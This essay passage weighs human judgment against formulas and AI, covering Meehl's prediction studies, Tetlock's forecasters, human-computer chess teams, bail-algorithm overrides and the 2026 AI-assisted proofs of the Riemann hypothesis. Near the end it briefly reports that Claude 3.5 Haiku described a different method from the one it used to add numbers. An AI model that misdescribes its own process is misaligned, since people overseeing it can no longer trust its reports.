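A better test is whether people with an overview make better predictions. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method an expert weighs the facts and makes a judgment, while the statistical method uses a formula or table instead. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every study, once an error was corrected in one that had seemed to favour the experts.

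In one of these studies, from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. A formula did the same using only school grades and one aptitude test. The counsellors had both of these, along with other test scores, a personality inventory and an eight-page form about hobbies and home life, and they interviewed each student. The counsellors' predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

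Another early study compared psychiatrists with a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Across all 343 patients, the scale classified about 81% correctly and the psychiatrists about 45%. Many of the scale's items were themselves clinical impressions, some of them highly interpretive. So the psychiatrists could supply useful facts, but adding them up by a fixed rule worked better than considering them as a whole. This is a problem for anyone who claims an overview, because an overview is supposed to help with putting facts together.

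*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behaviour and found that formulas and other mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 of the studies favoured the mechanical method, 64 were roughly a tie and eight favoured the experts. Those eight studies had nothing obvious in common. The experts' experience and professional training made little difference. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less.

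The formulas didn't have to be complex to perform this well. Grove and Meehl note that a formula often works nearly as well if it weights every fact equally. Its main advantage may be consistency, since it gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, and people often don't.

Meehl recognised that a person should sometimes override a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but the professor broke a leg this morning, a person who knows this should ignore the formula, even though it has been right for years. Nobody can list every possible accident in advance, but a person can use a relevant fact from anywhere, as Fodor's juror did with the missing moon.

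A broken leg is an unusually easy case, though, because the fact is certain and its effect is obvious. The college counsellors also had facts that the formula lacked, and using them did not help. People can benefit from overriding a formula only if they can tell facts that really change the outcome from details that only seem important.

### Forecasters with one big idea

An overview seems more likely to help in predicting world politics than college grades, because so many different things can affect political events. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent many years checking experts' political forecasts. He examined 28,000 forecasts by 284 experts and found that liberals did no better than conservatives, and optimists no better than pessimists (Long Now Foundation, 2007). Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that experts with more experience were no more accurate, and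 that experts did no better on their own subjects than on others. Expertise increased their confidence more than their accuracy.

The experts' style of thinking did make a difference. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* (Knowledge at Wharton), Tetlock explains it with a line from the ancient Greek poet Archilochus: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs apply one idea to every subject. Foxes distrust grand ideas, combine scraps of information that may conflict, and change their minds more readily when events surprise them.

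Foxes did better on both of Tetlock's measures, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. If one government in ten falls each year, someone who gives every government a 10% chance of falling will be perfectly calibrated but will not discriminate at all.

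Hedgehogs have a big picture in one ordinary sense, since they see a single principle behind many events. Newton did too, and it worked because planets, moons and tides obey the same laws. Political events seem to have too many causes for a single principle to explain them. By the compression test, hedgehogs give simplicity too much weight for a subject with so many exceptions. Foxes have breadth instead, which was more useful in politics.

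Tetlock found that a widely read outsider had a reasonable chance of forecasting as well as a specialist, though an outsider would be very unlikely to match a specialist at chess or surgery. This is some of the best evidence for the generalist, but Tetlock also found that simple algorithms did better than the experts.

### People and chess programs on the same team

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a 1998 match in León, Spain, in which he and Veselin Topalov could each consult a chess program (Kasparov 2010, *The Chess Master and the Computer*). He hoped that the programs would prevent blunders and leave the players free to concentrate on strategy. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid games a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculation.

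In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" chess tournament open to any combination of people and programs. Teams that combined the two dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the winners were two American amateurs rather than grandmasters. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, rated 1685 and 1398, used three computers. Kasparov attributed their success to their skill at getting the computers to look deeply into the right positions.

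So people did add something to the programs, and it was closer to an understanding of the programs than to a better understanding of chess, since the grandmasters they beat understood chess far better. The winners knew, for example, when to let one program keep calculating and when to check its analysis against another's.

By 2014 the advantage was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, reports on a tournament in which teams had so far played 96 games against programs running alone, winning 24, drawing 59 and losing 13, a score of about 56%. But the teams had played White, who moves first, more often than the programs had. They scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54%. Against one private program, which ran on very powerful hardware, they won four games, lost four and drew 22.

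The teams compare less well with computers playing alone on the quality of their moves than on their results. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to check moves from tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The teams chose Stockfish's top-ranked move more often than the programs playing alone did, but their average error per move was no smaller.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may now use any program. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more, and one of his wins came from an opponent's clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) blames this change on programs that use neural networks, and thinks people's main remaining hope is to manoeuvre slowly towards a goal too distant for the programs to detect. In one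 game of the final, he tried this and spent 37 moves forcing an opponent to advance a pawn. The next part of his plan would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules don't allow, and the game was a draw.

Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, says that by August 2026 the players in the 34th final had finished 54% of their games, and all of those games were draws. If some players could still see much that the programs missed, we would expect them to beat the players who couldn't. The draws don't prove that the players add nothing, though, because no program was competing alone.

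### People and AI on other tasks

Using both human judgment and a machine's predictions helps only if someone can tell which to believe when they disagree. Grove and Meehl illustrated the problem with dental school admissions. If a formula predicts that an applicant will do well and the admissions committee predicts the opposite, the school still has to either admit or reject the applicant.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments that measured how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well they did together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The results varied a great deal with the task and with who was stronger:

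| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |
| People better than AI alone | +0.46 |
| AI better than people alone | −0.54 |

One group of researchers had people do several tasks with AI that was right 73% of the time on its own in each task. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. When identifying birds in photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

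People could have gained from working with the AI on both spotting fake reviews and identifying birds. If their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right about 88% of the time on the reviews and 95% of the time on the birds. The people identifying birds were good at the task and got most of the possible gain. The people judging reviews were bad at it and did worse than if they had accepted all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

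If that is right, judging when a specialist is wrong depends largely on knowing the specialist's subject. Someone who has just lost to a specialist would then be less likely to succeed in correcting the winner from a broader point of view. Giving people the AI's reasons or its level of confidence did not help significantly either.

Vaccaro and colleagues covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, when AI was far weaker than it is now. In these experiments, human participation did harm when the AI was the stronger partner, as it now is on many more tasks. This doesn't necessarily mean that people make today's systems worse, because over 95% of the experimental setups had the AI give advice and a person make the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did better than either partner alone by 0.22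 standard deviations on average, although with so few experiments this could easily be chance.

### Cases outside the method

Most of these experiments therefore tested whether people can improve on a method by overriding it on the kind of case it was made for. A defender of human overview can reply that overview might instead help people notice when a case is unlike those the method was made for, as with the broken leg, or decide what the method should achieve.

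*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides evidence on unusual cases, drawn from bail hearings in a large American city. An algorithm estimated how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it and had information it lacked, for example about a defendant's mental health or finances.

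It is hard to tell whether an override was a good decision, because a judge who releases fewer people will see fewer of them rearrested, however well the judge predicts who is dangerous. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the 70% with the lowest predicted risk had been released instead. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if free, but the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released.

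On average, the judges' overrides increased the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, but the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They used the information the algorithm had in much the same way, but seem to have differed in how they used the information it lacked. In a survey, the successful judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also overreacted to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime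 while on release, they became more likely to jail low-risk defendants.

So some people can recognise relevant facts that a method leaves out, and do it well enough to improve on the method. Dreyfus's bettor needed this kind of breadth. Most of the judges lacked it, although all had the same opportunity to use it. The successful judges had no more experience than the others, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

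Other professions give mixed results. Angelova and colleagues cite a hiring study in which managers who often overrode a recommendation ended up with worse employees. In a study of radiologists, AI predictions improved the accuracy of their decisions on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. Research on the best political forecasters, including a study that Tetlock's field inspired, suggests that they are unusually good at separating useful information from noise, a skill that also set the successful judges apart.

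If people outperform an algorithm because they have information it lacks, their advantage may not last. Once researchers know that a defendant's financial resources matter, they can add them to the algorithm. People would then have to find something else it leaves out. They may always be able to, since no list of relevant factors is complete, but each addition leaves them less to find.

### Choosing what to aim for

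Two judges with the same perfectly accurate estimate of every defendant's risk can still disagree about whom to release, because the decision also depends on how they weigh the possible harms. Suppose one judge thinks that a missed court date or new arrest is four times as bad as keeping one defendant in jail until trial. That judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 25%, the point at which the expected harm of release equals the harm of detention. A judge who thinks it is only twice as bad should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%.

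Albright (2023) cites two other researchers who distinguish what a policy should aim for from how useful accurate predictions are. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the algorithm's recommendations changed but its predictions stayed the same. The change in recommendations alone affected judges' decisions. So whoever decides how to turn a prediction into a recommendation has some influence over what judges do, even if the judges believe they are only getting information about risk.

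This supports part of the defender's reply. Someone has to choose the goal, and being good at prediction doesn't qualify anyone to choose it. But that is not evidence that people who are worse at prediction choose better goals. It is hard to say what would count as evidence, because two people who want different things can't settle their disagreement by comparing scores. Researchers can test whether people foresee the consequences of the goals they choose, but that is another kind of prediction.

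Judgment about which research to pursue combines the two. It includes a prediction about whether a line of work will succeed, which anyone can check once the work is done. Chess teams offer a small test of this, because much of the players' job was deciding which moves their computers should investigate. Before a 2017 game against the Russian correspondence champion, Edwards prepared a new twelfth move that people and programs had overlooked because it seemed at first to lose a piece. Edwards thought it deserved a longer look, the computer confirmed that it was strong, and Edwards won. A few years later, programs were so good at finding such moves themselves that this kind of judgment was rarely enough to win a game.

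In chess, though, everyone agrees that the aim is to win. A medical charity may have to choose between a project that would probably cure a rare disease in children and one that would probably relieve a common kind of back pain. A good forecaster, human or machine, could estimate how likely each project is to succeed and how many people it would help. The charity would still have to decide how to weigh a child's life against many people's relief from pain.

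## The dispute over understanding in mathematics

In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and many mathematicians responded that solving problems had only ever been a means to understanding. Their position is much like that of someone who loses to a chess program and claims to see the big picture, but they have explained more carefully than most what understanding they think they still have.

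### What AI proved and what people contributed

According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), the run of results began in May, when an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture. OpenAI announced ten more major results in August, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September, and hundreds of results on a single day in October. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at NYU, announced that it can happen without any outside force, a result they also reached with heavy use of AI.

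The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that the hypothesis limits how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from the expected pattern. For example, there are 78,498 primes below a million, and the standard estimate is 78,628. The hypothesis implies that this gap never grows much faster than the square root of the number you count up to.

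The human contribution varied a great deal. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, whereas Alpöge guided Claude for months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a much simpler problem, and he led Claude to a similar situation in the real one. He wrote that Claude then "began to leave me in awe". For example, the argument needed a long chain of constructions, and Claude suggested its length.

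Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that separate checks on all 175,187 files, including one with an independently written checker, found no errors. So the hypothesis is true. But the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that for now "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

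### What mathematicians are trying to produce

In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians' success depends on whether their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math", not on meeting a quota of theorems. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, puts the same view more starkly, arguing that mathematical work produces human understanding and that theorems and proofs are its residue.

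Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, quoted Thurston in a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians in July. In the published version, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026), he breaks problem-solving into stages: finding a proof, checking it, explaining it clearly, getting other mathematicians to absorb it and working it into the textbooks in its best form. These stages used to advance together, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress on the rest. AI has greatly sped up finding and checking proofs, so that number can now rise while the other stages fall behind.

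Tao also thinks AI can explain a proof too smoothly. Human authors tend to slow down where they had trouble, adding an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which shows readers where to concentrate. His rule of thumb is that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would call a proof incomplete if no human could explain it, even if a computer had verified it.

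By that rule the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it, and the mathematician Brian Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" for Alpöge to release a proof he did not fully understand. The number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), disagreed in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, arguing that Alpöge could hardly have thrown the proof away. Calegari thought Conrad's attitude came from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that this is no longer the case. But he agreed with Thurston about the goal, and wrote that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

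### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they think that AI companies harm mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. Solving a famous problem has been a sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified for years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists therefore call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They think that companies may destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop if they mass-produce answers.

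The medallists also worry about students. A supervisor often suggests a problem to develop the student's skills, which won't happen if a machine supplies the answer. They add that ideas conceived by AI would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

The history of proof gives some support to the claim that problems are a proxy. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests that proof came to dominate mathematics because it was the only practical way to check intuitions on a large scale, not because proof was what made mathematics valuable.

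### Replies to the declaration

More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week. Timothy Gowers, who won the medal in 1998, did not, and Gowers (2026) explained his reasons in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*. He agreed that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies that the difference between two cubes is never itself a cube. He wrote out the gaps between successive cubes, then the gaps between those gaps, and so on:

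| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| Gaps | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Gaps between gaps | 12, 18, 24 |
| Next gaps | 6, 6 |

He found that this always ends in a constant, which for *n*th powers is *n*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*). That didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but he understood the topic much better when teachers later covered it, because he had discovered it himself.

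Gowers objected to the idea that understanding is the primary goal for all mathematicians. He saw a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, to those who mainly want to understand and use problems to get there. He thought having both had been good for mathematics, and he didn't want to tell a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and also did not sign, is near the problem-solving end. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it.

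This makes the loss harder to dismiss. After a machine has found the proof, people can still pursue understanding for its own sake, but those who wanted it to solve problems have lost much of their reason to pursue it.

Gowers's group at Cambridge had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by working out how people prove them. Language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights, so the group has lost one of its main motives, and Gowers says it has had to accept Sutton's bitter lesson. This shows that developers can build a theorem-proving system without a theory of how people find proofs. The system may still work the way people do, since it may have picked up human methods from the proofs it trained on.

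Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the medallists that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expected their objections to seem less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Nguyen argues that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed. Geometric constructions gave way to symbolic calculation, and later came numerical methods and computer-assisted proofs. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups took decades and fills thousands of pages, which is already more than any one person can fully absorb. Mathematicians constantly use theorems they haven't fully understood, and Nguyen thinks verified machine proofs just give them more such theorems to use. Finding longitude at sea also once took enormous effort, and people don't regret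 that satellites now do it.

Nguyen is right that no individual has to understand everything. But the human authors who classified the finite simple groups understood their own parts of the proof, and a mathematician who uses a theorem without having digested it can usually ask someone who has. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, perhaps no one had digested large parts of it. The comparison with longitude also works only for people who want the answer, as a sailor wants to know where the ship is, so it doesn't address Thurston's wish for people to think better.

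The other response in Proofs and Prompts is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, who also agrees that mathematics is about understanding. Doğan points out that universities and journals have rewarded mathematicians for output for decades, and so finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing it. Doğan asks why we should assume that AI could become extremely good at proving theorems and still lack something fundamental.

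### Three claims about understanding

The claim that AI has the proofs but people have the understanding could mean that AI systems don't understand the mathematics they produce, that they understand it in a form people can't read, or that human understanding is worth having no matter how much AI understands.

The declaration argues mainly that human understanding is worth having. It describes how problems have benefited students and the shared body of ideas, and warns that people could lose these benefits. It doesn't discuss whether an AI system could grasp a concept. The medallists would have no reason to withdraw their argument even if Claude understood prime numbers better than any person. Similarly, someone learning Italian to read Dante may want to continue even after a machine has translated Dante perfectly.

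The declaration is about what mathematicians should want, and people can agree with it while holding any of the four positions on what understanding is. Its thousands of signatures are therefore not evidence that understanding differs in kind from the ability to prove theorems. Evidence that AI lacks some part of mathematical understanding has to come from what AI cannot do.

### What the models lacked in August

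In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, written a few days after OpenAI's ten August results, Gowers (2026) tried to work out where the models were still weak. He called the results extraordinarily impressive, but noticed that nearly all the most famous ones were examples or counterexamples. One was a group (an algebraic structure) of a type nobody had managed to construct before. The general theorems the models had proved were mostly less remarkable.

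He didn't think the models had a special talent for counterexamples. They know a great deal of mathematics and work very fast, so they do well when the best approach is to try many fairly ordinary ideas until one works, and mathematicians can find some kinds of example that way. But they seemed to lack a "nose" for whether an approach was getting anywhere. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it often said that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but less so after five such reductions without obvious progress.

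A sense of which approaches are promising matters because the number of possible routes grows quickly with the length of a proof. If a proof takes 20 steps and each step offers ten reasonable things to try, there are 10<sup>20</sup> routes. A mathematician who can correctly dismiss eight of the ten options at each step has only 2<sup>20</sup> routes left, or about a million. If a machine dismisses nothing, running it a million times faster lets it search only six steps deeper.

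Gowers gave two reasons why more training might not give models a nose for promising ideas. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so models get few examples of people abandoning bad ideas, and a system that can try everything has little need to learn what to skip. But he thought models would probably develop one, perhaps quite soon. He would be confident that they had if one produced a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which asks how many points you can choose in a certain kind of grid without any three forming a line. That proof used a method he had never thought of trying, greatly improved on earlier results and quickly led to much new work.

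The contrast between counterexamples and theorems did not last, because the Riemann hypothesis is a general theorem and harder than any of the counterexamples. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's October release had already included a result on a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

It is less clear whether the models can now judge which ideas are promising. A blind search could not have found the Riemann proof, but Alpöge narrowed the search by choosing which two ideas to combine and where to apply them. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent ones by AI, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. By Alpöge's account, Claude outperformed him near the end, which suggests that it could judge what was promising once it was in the right area. People in chess teams once guided their programs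 in a similar way, until the programs no longer needed it.

Nobody can yet say whether the proof passes the cap-set test. In March Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because they expect a proof to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says the proof contains new ideas, and a number theorist whom Torres cites says it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Williams reports that it is too long, broad and rough for mathematicians to tell whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere. It is a good early sign that, according to McBurnett, the company Axiom had extended the method to a more general version of the hypothesis within ten days, though Axiom's result still depends on three published theorems.

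### Theories, definitions and problems

Solving problems is only part of mathematics. In an interview published on 1 September, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that AI models still struggled with intuition, building theories and identifying the right questions (Li and Litt, 2026). Tao considers building theories at least as important as solving problems. Big-picture understanding seems most useful for this work, because a theory shows how many results are connected.

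The best-known AI results since then don't refute Litt, because they all answer questions that people had already asked. But they are also poor evidence for his view. AI companies choose famous problems because everyone can recognise success, and Lean can check a proof in a day. Nothing can check a theory that way, because its value depends on how much it helps with later work. So we would expect to hear about AI's proofs before its theories even if AI were equally good at both.

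Proving theorems and framing definitions also overlap more than they seem to. Gowers points out that to prove that everything with one property also has another, mathematicians often look for a third property that links them. Finding a useful one is a small act of definition, and a system that proves hard theorems probably does it often. But AI has not clearly produced a definition that makes a whole subject easier. McBurnett reports that Alpöge himself thinks the real lesson of the proof is that mathematicians still lack the right concepts. The proof may already contain those concepts, or someone may have to invent them.

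People chose the Riemann hypothesis as the problem, and Claude chose many of the steps towards proving it. The finished proof is evidence that Claude can predict which steps will help, but not that it could choose a problem worth a decade of other people's work.

AI has also done some of the work that Tao hoped to reserve for people. In August he wrote that AI-written mathematics tended to dwell on trivialities and hurry past the interesting parts. In November Jimmie Adriazola, directing Claude, produced a readable 73-page account of the Riemann proof that identifies the steps it takes on trust. About ninety people and their coding agents also examined a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that a mathematician had written without AI. They found 293 false statements and showed that the argument depended on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. Noticing this dependence requires an overview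 of the argument, but we can't tell how much of that overview came from the people and how much from the agents.

### What a proof of 17 million lines shows

If each line could be written in only two ways, there would be 2<sup>17,000,000</sup> possible proofs of that length, a number with more than five million digits. So something must have guided the search, but it need not have been a view of the whole proof. The files average fewer than 100 lines each, and Lean reports an error whenever one file fails to prove what another needs. A system could write short pieces, use Lean's errors to find the gaps, and continue until there were none, much as members of the jury that changes every day work from each other's notes.

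The proof's length shows very little. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it has to prove every known theorem it uses that Lean's library lacks. A human author would just cite those theorems. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026) reports that Alpöge also admitted the code is full of junk. Within days, some of his colleagues, working with Claude, had rewritten it in about 300,000 lines. So if Claude had some understanding that people couldn't read, at least part of the difficulty was in the writing, not the ideas.

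Explanations are better evidence of an overview, but they aren't always reliable. When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result, it provided one proof in ordinary mathematical language and another in Lean. Torres describes a paper showing that the two don't correspond, so checking the Lean version may provide no evidence that the written proof is correct. There was a similar mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and described another.

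The best sign that Claude saw how the parts of the Riemann proof fitted together is its suggestion about the length of the chain. Getting that right required relating one construction to the needs of the whole argument. But this is a single example, chosen by an admiring collaborator. Stronger evidence would come from changing one of the proof's assumptions, asking Claude which later steps would fail, and checking its answers in Lean.

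Alpöge saw the strategy but probably not every step. Other experts could at first make no sense of the outline he published, and one told Quanta Magazine that "it reads like it was written by an insane person". Rubinstein began a guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems, and by 22 November it ran to 265 pages. The guide still relied on thirteen hypotheses stated in familiar terms and proved none of them outright. People who said they still had the understanding could not yet have meant understanding of this proof.

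They may have meant an understanding of why the theorem ought to be true, which doesn't require a proof. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. There are six ways to write 100 like this, 28 for 1,000 and 5,402 for a million. If primes are scattered roughly at random, the number of ways should keep growing, and it would be astonishing if some huge number had none. Gowers says he understands pretty well why the conjecture is true, but that this would be of limited help in proving it. Mathematicians can keep this kind of understanding when machines find the proofs, but they have written it down many times, so the machines could have learned it too.
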